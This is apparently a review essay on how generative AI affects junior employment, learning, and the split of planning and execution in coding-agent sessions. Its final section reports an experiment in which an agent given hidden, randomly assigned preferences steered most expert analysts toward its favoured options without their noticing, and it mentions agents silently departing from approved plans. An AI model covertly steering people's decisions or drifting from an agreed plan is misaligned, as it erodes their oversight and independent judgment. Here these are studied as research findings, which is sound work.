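*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by their 2023 exposure scores and tracks employment at each age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

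Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so total employment in the most exposed group still rose by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall.

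In August 2025 the same team reported a 13 percent fall, and in November it reported 16 percent. Those estimates adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so they aren't comparable with the 19 percent. On the current measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next eleven months.

Firms made this change by hiring fewer young people. Departures fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations, whereas we would expect them to rise if firms were replacing their existing young staff. Base pay hardly varied with exposure, although ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares.

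Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people in each occupation use Claude mostly for automation or for augmentation. When an occupation's automation measure was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for people aged 22 to 25 and 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, with almost no difference for those over 40. Augmentation had no clear link with young people's employment, but employment growth among workers aged 41 to 49 was about 2 points higher in occupations where augmentation was more common. The automation result held with more recent Claude data.

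This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously vary with how people use Claude. But occupations in which people hand whole tasks to Claude may have other things in common that hurt beginners, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal.

### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores describe occupations. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger 2025, updated May 2026) compares employers instead. It combines LinkedIn résumés with job advertisements for 281,111 US firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its own work. By March 2025, the 10,433 adopters made up less than 4 percent of the firms but had 16 percent of the jobs.

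Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9 percent at adopters relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Hosseini and Lichtinger also measured changes from each firm's first such advertisement. The decline in junior employment began about two quarters after it and reached 8 percent after eight quarters. Here too, the decline came from reduced hiring. Juniors at adopters left less often, and their promotion rate rose slightly.

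This design can rule out more alternative explanations than the payroll comparison can. It compares juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, so a shock to the whole firm cannot explain the result. It also allows juniors and seniors in each industry to follow separate paths, which accounts for a general cut in junior hiring across the technology industry. Juniors at adopters were no more sensitive than others to surprise changes in interest rates.

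Firms choose whether to adopt AI, however. Adopters average 546 employees, against 108 at other firms, and more than half of adopters are in information or professional services. A firm that hired too many graduates in 2021 and later tried AI to save money would look like evidence for the AI explanation. But firms whose staff use chatbots on their own initiative count as non-adopters, which probably makes the estimate too small.

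### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk of claiming unemployment insurance in each US state and major occupation group. Workers in AI-exposed occupations usually have a much lower risk than others. That gap began to narrow in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and the exposed workers' risk leveled off after the launch. The narrowing closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. When the model let exposed occupations respond differently to that rate, the period after ChatGPT had no significant additional effect.

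These results are good evidence against a wave of AI layoffs but much weaker evidence about beginners, because a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, and both studies that found a decline in junior employment traced it to reduced hiring.

Frank and colleagues recognized this problem and also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage, and this gap appeared before ChatGPT launched. They were also underrepresented in better-paid jobs generally, and neither gap widened suddenly at the launch. This pattern looks more like a broad slump in graduate hiring than an effect of ChatGPT.

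Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own checks do not rule out this explanation. In each check, they compared employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, while allowing for another possible cause.

| What the comparison allows for | Growth gap, in percentage points | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | Very unlikely |
| Occupation's sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | Very unlikely |
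| Share of its jobs offering remote work | 15.2 | Very unlikely |
| Share of its workers with a college degree | 9.1 | Borderline |
| All three | 8.0 | Yes |

Controlling for education halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. Education may be a separate cause of the gap, for instance if pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared. It may also be part of how AI affects employment, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The payroll data can't distinguish these explanations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

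The two teams disagree about interest rates partly because they measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used each occupation's sensitivity to rate changes before 2020, which mostly reflects goods-producing industries and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected offices. Frank and colleagues used the interest rate itself, which rose while AI tools were spreading, so they may have attributed some of AI's effect to interest rates.

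The timing also partly fits both accounts. During the pandemic boom in exposed occupations, young people's employment in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and their relative employment then fell about 17 points further. The end of the boom can explain the return to the earlier level but not the later decline, which continued after interest rates had started to fall.

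National survey data show a gap in the same direction as the payroll data, but a smaller one. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 in the survey. They differed in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew faster in exposed jobs in the survey data. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may account for some of that difference.

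In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on employers' administrative records, Tucker found that hiring of people aged 22 to 24 dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release in the industries and states most exposed to AI, and their employment there fell by 12 percent over ten quarters. Interest rates might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment, and some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

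Other studies find little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The 2026 figures had some link with remote work. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, is harder to reconcile with Hosseini and Lichtinger's findings. According to Frank and colleagues, the New York Fed's researchers found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates.

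Most likely, graduate hiring weakened in 2022 for reasons other than AI, and AI has since weakened it further, though nobody has isolated by how much.

### What fewer junior jobs say about tasks

Even if AI caused the whole decline in junior employment, it wouldn't follow that AI does only junior tasks, because employers have several reasons to cut junior jobs first.

The simplest explanation is that not hiring someone is easier than firing someone, and the people a firm doesn't hire are mostly young. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, the economists Rodgers and Kassens tested AI against other causes, such as weaker overall demand for labor, and attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills. Higher Ed Dive quotes their description of a "low-hire, low-fire" economy,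 in which firms keep the staff they have. If AI made a law firm's partners more productive and the firm decided it needed fewer lawyers, it could still make the cut by hiring fewer associates the next year.

Hosseini and Lichtinger think junior employment fell too soon after ChatGPT for automation to be the whole explanation, and suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. If those firms overestimated AI, the decline could reverse. Firms may also keep senior staff to check AI's work, as in Xu and colleagues' model, in which case we can infer little about what AI can do from the survival of senior jobs.

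AI can reduce the number of junior jobs even if it only helps juniors do their work. If ten junior analysts write 50 reports a week and AI makes each of them 25 percent faster, eight can write the same 50. The firm needs the other two only if it can sell more reports.

Job advertisements give more direct evidence about tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match 355,013 advertisements from 1,000 firms to O\*NET tasks. At firms that adopted AI, the tasks most exposed to it dropped out of junior advertisements faster than the least exposed ones, and this gap was 15 to 17 percentage points larger than at other firms. The most exposed tasks did not drop out of senior advertisements. The junior result is only marginally significant, but it suggests that AI is taking over some of what juniors used to do. Their theoretical model also allows juniors with AI to take on senior tasks,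 but they found little sign of that.

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany came closer to separating the level of the work from the age of the worker. They asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more staff. Half the managers read about standardized entry-level tasks, such as maintaining data, and the others read about entry-level tasks that require judgment, such as handling complicated customer inquiries. The managers then rated, on a five-point scale, their willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. The average was 3.2 for standardized tasks and about half a point lower for judgment tasks. The kind of work mattered, as the bottom-up claim predicts, but even for judgment tasks the average was not far below the middle of the scale.

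Before reading either scenario, 31 percent of respondents with a view on entry-level hiring expected AI to reduce it over two years. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would increase hiring of experienced workers, but 25 percent expected to hire fewer of them and only 10 percent expected to hire more. So senior jobs may also be at risk, though less than junior ones. Answers about hypothetical decisions are weaker evidence than payroll data, although most of the respondents run their firms.

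### Where the next experts come from

Junior work produces reports and code, and it also trains people for senior roles. An associate who has checked the cross-references in two hundred contracts has seen many liability caps, and partners learned some of what they know by doing this work.

Hosseini and Lichtinger, following a model by Garicano and Rayo, describe routine work as what juniors give firms in exchange for this training. Suppose a law firm pays an associate $90,000 a year and a partner spends $30,000 worth of time teaching her. If her routine work is worth $125,000, the firm comes out $5,000 ahead. If software can do the same work for $25,000, hiring her costs the firm $95,000 more than buying the software. The firm might recover the difference once she is an expert, but by then she may work for a competitor. Each firm may therefore prefer to leave the training to others, even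 if all of them will need experts in ten years.

Employment records can't yet show whether there will be fewer senior workers, since someone hired at 23 in 2023 is only 26 now. The senior staff that AI-adopting firms are keeping learned their work before generative AI. Some firms already want recruits who need less training. Rost and Stephany cite research on software jobs that found the remaining junior advertisements asked for more experience and problem-solving. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) describes how leading South Korean technology companies stopped recruiting cohorts of beginners, and reports that entry-level positions made up only 4.4 percent of information-technology advertisements. It also cautions that hiring was weakening before ChatGPT, which makes the cause hard to establish.

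The loss matters less if juniors can learn as well with AI as they did from routine work. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) makes the optimistic case that a good assistant gives a new analyst immediate access to examples, explanations and earlier analyses that used to take months to find. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that AI assistance raised productivity in customer support by about 14 percent, with the largest gains among novices. But doing better work with the tool doesn't prove that a worker has learned anything.

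Anthropic tested learning directly in a randomized trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the rest had only the instructions and examples. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used. They knew about the quiz in advance, but Anthropic also encouraged them to work fast.

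The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Scores differed most on debugging. People who wrote their own code made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them, which Anthropic suspects is how they learned. They would also need debugging skills to oversee code written by AI.

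Anthropic then watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
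| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. So people can apparently learn with an assistant if they use it to understand the work. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been stronger programmers. The quiz also came right after the task, so it doesn't measure what people would remember a year later. With those limits, the most relevant comparison for an employer is between the first row and the last. People who had the AI write everything finished two and a half minutes faster than those who asked it about concepts, but scored 26 points lower.

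## Coding agents: who plans and who executes

The bottom-up claim should hold most easily in software. Tests quickly show whether code works, and models can learn from the huge amount of code developers have published. Coding tools also keep transcripts, so researchers can count who decided what. On average, people make most planning decisions and the agent makes most execution decisions, which supports the claim. But the agent makes some planning decisions too, and the counts don't show which decisions mattered.

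### From finishing a line to finishing a task

GitHub, the largest website for open-source software, opened its AI tool Copilot to all developers in June 2022. Copilot suggested code as a developer typed. The developer could write the first line of a function, giving its name and inputs, and Copilot would fill in the rest. The developer had already decided that the program needed this function, so the AI worked entirely within a person's plan. *Waypoint* (2026) describes developers in this period as still directing the work and assembling the pieces, while spending considerable effort checking and repairing the AI's code.

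A coding agent does more between instructions. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines it as a language model working in a loop, in which it reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, looks at the results, and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Suppose customers in Portugal can't check out of an online shop. With Copilot, the developer finds the faulty file, works out the cause and gets help typing the fix. With an agent, she can describe the symptom and let the agent search the files, guess at a cause, edit the code and test it. The agent then chooses which cause to investigate first, a choice the developer makes herself when she uses Copilot.

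### Copilot moved developers towards coding

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) found that developers with access to GitHub Copilot spent less of their time planning and managing, although they might be expected to spend more if AI takes over execution. GitHub gave free Copilot access to the maintainers of open-source projects that ranked highly on a secret internal list. Developers just above and just below the cutoff were probably much alike, so a difference between them should reflect the effect of Copilot.

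Over the two years from July 2022, coding's share of eligible developers' activity rose by 5.4 percentage points, and project management's share fell by 10. Coding here means uploading changes, starting new versions of a project and proposing changes to other people's projects. Project management means dealing with reported problems, organizing the work and reviewing other people's proposals. The effects were largest in the third quarter and later shrank to about 2.5 percent for coding and 8 percent for project management.

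Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the shift to Copilot making coding easier, which led developers to do more of it. Developers also had less need to ask other people for help, and they worked in projects with far fewer collaborators. Some of the management work that disappeared may therefore have been answering questions rather than planning. We can't separate the two in the data, because developers discuss a project's long-term aims on the same message board where users report faults.

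The direction of the shift is easier to believe than its size. Two other statistical methods also showed a move towards coding, but something besides the developers' own use of Copilot probably contributed to the 10-point fall in project management. Near the cutoff, about 10 percent of developers without free access used Copilot at some point, and free access raised this to about 16 percent. Project management took up about 40 percent of activity, so even if all of that 16 percent had stopped doing it, the average would have fallen by only about 6.5 points.

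### Counting decisions in a session

Copilot's records show how developers divided their time, but not who made which decision. Anthropic examined that directly in a June 2026 study of about 400,000 interactive sessions with its agent Claude Code, held by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed every meaningful decision, labeled it as planning or execution, and credited it to the user or to Claude. Averaged across sessions, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

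In a hypothetical session, an accountant who has never written a program asks Claude Code for a script to automate her monthly check that the payments in the payroll ledger match the bank statement. The script should match payments by employee number and amount, allow for a three-day delay at the bank, list mismatches without correcting them, and leave the original ledger file unchanged. She wants it tested on the March records, where she has already found four errors by hand.

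| Decision | Level | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the manual check with a script | Planning | Accountant |
| Match payments by employee number and amount | Planning | Accountant |
| Allow three days for the bank | Planning | Accountant |
| List mismatches without correcting them | Planning | Accountant |
| Finish when the script finds the four errors in March | Planning | Accountant |
| Skip payments that have no employee number | Planning | Claude |
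| Add up payments to the same person on the same day | Planning | Claude |
| Leave the original ledger file unchanged | Execution | Accountant |
| Write the script in Python | Execution | Claude |
| Choose the tool that reads the bank's file | Execution | Claude |
| Divide the script into functions | Execution | Claude |
| Choose the commands that test it | Execution | Claude |

The accountant made five of the seven planning decisions (71 percent) and one of the five execution decisions (20 percent), so her session was close to the average.

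After a user's first message, Claude might open two files, write a script, run it, hit an error in the dates, correct it and run it again before the user types anything else. In Anthropic's data, a typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions. Users who hand over the plan therefore have fewer chances to object while Claude is working.

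### What expertise adds

The model also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, on five levels from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating covers knowledge of the subject, not programming, so the accountant could count as an expert.

| | Novice | Higher levels |
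|---|---|---|
| Actions per prompt | 5 | 12 (expert) |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 (expert) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Gave up after trouble without writing any code | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

A session counts as a verified success only if the model judges that it succeeded and finds firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matches the request, or a user who says the result is right. If the accountant gets what she wanted but closes the window without running a test or saying so, her session may not count. So a 30 percent rate of verified success doesn't mean that 70 percent of sessions failed.

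The success rates compare people doing similar work of similar value in the same month. The raw figures for actions and words do not, and they overstate the effect of expertise, evidently in part because experts bring different work. Once Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the version of Claude, each step up the expertise scale went with 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more words. Over four steps, that is about 40 percent more actions and 60 percent more words, while the raw figures show more than twice the actions and five times the words.

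Another weakness of the ratings is that the expertise and success scores come from the same transcript. Someone Claude has to keep correcting will probably score lower on both, which could create part of the link between them.

Programming experience mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. The accountant can check a list of mismatched payments without reading the script that made it. But she probably can't tell whether the script will fail when the bank changes its file format, and nothing in the transcript would record that.

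Over the seven months, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while operating software rose from 14 to 21 percent, and writing documents and analyzing data together rose from about 10 to 20 percent. The estimated value of an average session rose by 27 percent, based on what freelancers charge for similar work. The rise was 43 percent for building software, 34 percent for operating it and 32 percent for fixing it, so it didn't come only from a change in the mix of tasks. Anthropic treats these prices as rough and uses them mainly to compare tasks.

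### What the 70 and 20 percent leave out

Anthropic checked its labels against automatic records of each session. More than 90 percent of the sessions labeled as writing or changing code did contain code changes, but the records cannot show who chose the approach. The labels also matched those of a stronger reference model in most sessions. Anthropic compared them with a model's labels because it thought the sessions might be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct.

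The planning share also depends on where the model draws the line between planning and execution. If it had classified the rule about missing employee numbers as "what code to write", the accountant's planning share would have been 83 percent instead of 71, though nobody would have done anything differently. And if Claude suggests three approaches and the user types "the second one", the model has to attribute that decision to either Claude or the user. A user's share of the planning decisions therefore doesn't show that the user planned independently.

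In some sessions, Claude may have written the messages attributed to the user. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) that when an agent starts other agents, its instructions to them can look just like a person's. A spot check of 100 messages from the user with the most advanced workflows found no obvious cases of this. If many people work this way, though, some of Claude's planning would count as theirs.

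Counting decisions also gives them all equal weight. A payment without an employee number may be what the monthly check ought to catch, such as a salary paid to someone who doesn't exist. Claude decided to skip such payments, and that counts as just one of the twelve decisions in the accountant's session. The script would still find the four errors in March, the accountant would say it worked, and the session would count as a verified success.

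Anthropic's study leaves out non-interactive runs, so its 70 and 20 percent figures describe only sessions in which a person took part. Users presumably make few of the execution decisions in non-interactive runs, since nobody is at the keyboard. Their share of the planning is harder to guess, because a person may have written a detailed plan before starting the run.

### Three outside studies of Claude

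Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain AI companies release only the data they want people to see. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use its usage data to study their own questions (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Claude answered each question for about 250,000 conversations per group, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of categories. Anthropic could check their work for accuracy, privacy and confidential information, but had no say over the findings. The questions and conclusions were therefore independent of Anthropic, but the research still relied on its data and its model. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the samples also exclude company accounts.

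The fullest results come from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, where Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations on Claude's chat website from late April and early May for *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. The sample excludes Claude Code, so it shows whether people also stay in charge when they use a chatbot. In 72 percent of conversations the person led and the AI assisted. In 18 percent the AI worked alone or with minimal human input. The 72 percent is close to Anthropic's 70 percent, but it is a share of whole conversations, while Anthropic measured the share of decisions within each session.

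A person can lead a conversation while doing little planning. Most people gave Claude vague, high-level goals, and 41 percent of conversations got the lowest score for breaking the work into steps, meaning that the person asked for everything at once. In those conversations, the person chooses the goal and reacts to the result, while Claude chooses the approach, which Anthropic also counts as planning.

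Claude worked most independently on presentations, where 59 percent of conversations involved little or no human input, and on converting documents between formats, at 53 percent. The share was only 5 percent for personal medical guidance. But someone who asks a medical question and then decides what to do is using the AI as an expert adviser, the role of Ide and Talamàs's solver. The scale counts this as human-led, although the knowledge comes from the AI. These shares are therefore weaker evidence than they seem of bottom-up automation, in which AI produces documents while people keep control of important matters.

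Shao and colleagues also rated the stakes and found that 56 percent of conversations involving a task concerned work that affects other people, is hard to undo or could do serious damage. People used Claude's output unchanged in 21 percent of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13 percent of the highest-stakes ones. Reworking the output was the most common response at every level. It rose from 46 percent at the lowest stakes to 60 percent at the second-highest level, then fell to 52 percent at the highest, where more people asked Claude to explain its answer instead. Shao and colleagues first interpret this as closer scrutiny and later as a possible weakening of oversight, and the totals are consistent with either interpretation.

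About half of the conversations hit an obstacle. In 42 percent of those, the person left something out of the plan, and Claude then misread the request and made an error in the work. Software debugging was among the topics where obstacles were common but often led to something useful. When people challenged Claude's reasoning, the outcome was productive 82 percent of the time.

The team tested each of the questions behind these figures on only ten public conversations. Claude's labels at first matched the researchers' 56 percent of the time, and the team rewrote the questions until the labels matched completely on the same conversations. That match is weak evidence that Claude labeled the other quarter of a million conversations accurately.

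METR studied Claude Code using conversations from individual subscribers who had agreed to share their data. It compared how long tasks took with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. The early results suggest that newer models save more time, and that Claude's estimates were correlated with developers' actual times in an earlier study. These results concern speed, so they don't show who planned the work. They could still matter for planning, because a developer who gets more code in a day also has more decisions and results to deal with.

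METR's experiment in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 20 percent. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that a follow-up experiment gave unreliable results because more developers refused to work without AI, and so didn't take part, and because METR couldn't accurately time people who ran several agents at once.

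Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people feel when using Claude. In its early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. This suggests that Claude's manner could affect how readily people question it, which would matter if they relied on disagreement to catch a bad plan, though the study offers little evidence about who plans.

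### How engineers describe design and review

Transcripts don't show what developers decide before they open the tool. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51 percent of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill, and 59 percent said they did so when it was faster or easier to do the task themselves. Of those who delegated, 41 percent used different models at different stages, such as planning and implementation, so some developers use AI to help with the plan as well as the code.

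Many developers now put most of their effort into planning. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers reported that a good plan let agents work unsupervised for long periods, in one case for days. A developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) preferred settling the design first to changing the code later, because it left less to review and repair. This matches the bottom-up claim in one respect, because people move up to design while the agent writes the code.

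The agents also help to write the plans. Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* had the agent interview them for missing details before it started, which exposed assumptions they hadn't noticed. This improves the plan but makes it harder to say whose plan it is. *Waypoint* cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 16,991 runs by programming agents. Suitable plans helped the agents solve more problems, but agents given poor plans did worse than those with no plan, and agents often departed from their plans. A developer who approves a plan and never looks at the code may not know that the agent didn't follow it.

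Design is also where some engineers find AI least reliable. Willison (2026), on his programming blog, quotes the engineer Lalit Maganti, who spent weeks pursuing AI-suggested architectures that seemed productive but did not hold up. Maganti argues that implementation has a right answer, at least locally, because the code runs and the tests pass, while design has no such check. One engineer's project is thin evidence, but his explanation is consistent with the reinforcement-learning exposure index, which scores work higher when its results are easy to verify.

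### Whether the planning share has moved

Anthropic gives one average for the whole seven months, so we can't tell from its study whether users made more or fewer of the planning decisions in April than in October. The rising value of tasks doesn't answer the question, since a person can plan a more valuable task just as fully. Claude Code's longest unattended stretches also grew, from 25 minutes in September 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, according to the newsletter Latent Space, which cites Anthropic's figures. But Claude might be choosing more of the goals in that time, or only carrying out more steps of somebody else's plan.

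Even a monthly average could mislead if people do more of the planning when analyzing data than when repairing code. The move from repair to analysis would then raise their overall share of planning, and it could hide a fall within each kind of work. Anthropic suggests instead tracking how much expertise helps. If experts' advantage over novices shrinks, models may be supplying judgment that people used to provide.

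Some planning may already be missing from the study's data. *Designing Loops* quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, saying that he no longer prompts Claude and instead writes loops, which are programs that prompt Claude repeatedly and work out what to do next. The person who writes a loop decides its purpose and when it should stop, but the software chooses the next task on each run, which Anthropic's definition would count as planning. If nobody is present, the data omit those decisions, so users' share of planning decisions could stay near 70 percent in the recorded sessions while AI's share grows overall.

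## An experiment on experts' judgment calls

In the coding sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, but a transcript can't always show whose preference a decision reflects. To avoid this problem, two Anthropic researchers and a member of the company's fellowship program set an agent's preferences by coin flip. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that experts usually chose the option the agent had been assigned to prefer.

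### Five decisions about a farming cooperative

The 50 participants were professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect. Each acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidized an advisory service for any member farm that wanted it. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it, and wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent. Participants worked with Claude Code for about an hour and delivered an estimate of the gain, a range around it and a recommendation.

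The task contained five decisions with two defensible options each, which the data scientist Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists.

| Decision | Options | Why experts could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Advice may raise both harvests and costs |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | Each relies on an assumption that the data can't confirm |
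| Farms covered | All members, or enrolled farms | Farms that volunteered may gain more than the others would |
| Weighting | By production, or equally per farm | Large and small farms may not benefit equally |
| Recommendation | Roll out, or discontinue | The estimate may be close to the board's threshold |

A levels adjustment compares enrolled farms with other farms after allowing for known differences, such as size. It misleads if the enrolled farms also differ in ways nobody recorded, such as having better managers. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed after the service began, and it misleads if the two groups were already changing at different rates.

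A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference between participants whose agents favored opposite options must come from which option the agent favored.

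### How often the analysts followed the agent

On the first four decisions, participants chose the option their agent favored 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The agent's lean therefore raised the share of people choosing an option by 72 percentage points, from about 14 percent when their agent favored the alternative to about 86 percent when it favored that option.

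| What the lean could affect | Effect, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option people chose on the four analytical decisions | 72 | Below 0.001 |
| Whether people abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 | Below 0.001 |
| Whether people recommended rolling out or discontinuing | 17 | 0.069 |
| Whether people recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |

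The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the lean had no effect. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, the effects on the recommendation could be due to chance. With only 50 participants, the data are consistent both with no effect on the recommendation and with one twice as large as 17 points.

People who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. The effect was 53 points, so about 7 percent switched when the agent agreed with them. But the agent gave its view first on 77 percent of the decisions, so this result probably rests on a few dozen cases out of 200.

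Most participants therefore had no stated position for the agent to overturn. On 39 percent of the decisions, they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this with anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal people hear pulls their later judgments towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974. The agent also gave reasons for its proposal, but rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

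Participants with more experience or less trust in AI were not reliably better at resisting, though a sample of 50 would reveal only large differences. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years of experience in analysis, and all of them were new to farming. A specialist in farm economics would probably have had firmer views on how to measure productivity.

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Participants who always followed the agent's lean were as confident as the others.

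People who leave out the agent aren't necessarily deceiving themselves. Someone who accepts a colleague's argument will usually justify the choice with the argument, without naming the colleague. But professionals can also be wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents manipulated listing prices. The prices influenced the estate agents as much as they influenced students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

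### How four small choices settle the recommendation

The lean on the final recommendation may have had a weaker effect because the board's threshold left analysts less to decide. An analyst who has estimated a gain of 6 percent can hardly recommend ending the service. Analysts had most of their discretion in the four choices that produced the estimate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most favorable combination of choices gives a gain of 5.5 percent and that switching any one choice lowers the estimate by one percentage point.

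| Unfavorable choices | Estimated gain | Combinations that give it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 6 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 4 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1 |

Five of the sixteen combinations clear the board's threshold, five fall short, and six land inside it. Each choice looks minor on its own, but an analyst who accepts all four leans gets one of the sixteen results at random and makes the recommendation that follows from it.

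The real results were similar. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations from the four coin flips alone, compared with 61 percent if they always guessed the more common one. They call this analysis exploratory, and the rule would probably predict less well for another 50 people than for the 50 it was fitted to. They publicly registered their analysis plan, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result, but only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters more for the borderline results than for the 72-point effect, which is unlikely to depend on the choice of analysis.

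Method choices don't always add up this way. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each, with no person involved, on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 research teams had already studied with the same data. Prompting the agents to adopt the outlook of an anti-immigration researcher changed their methods, but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, so no single choice had much effect on the result, whereas each Greenfields analyst produced one. The Greenfields data were also synthetic, and in another dataset all sixteen combinations might support the same policy.

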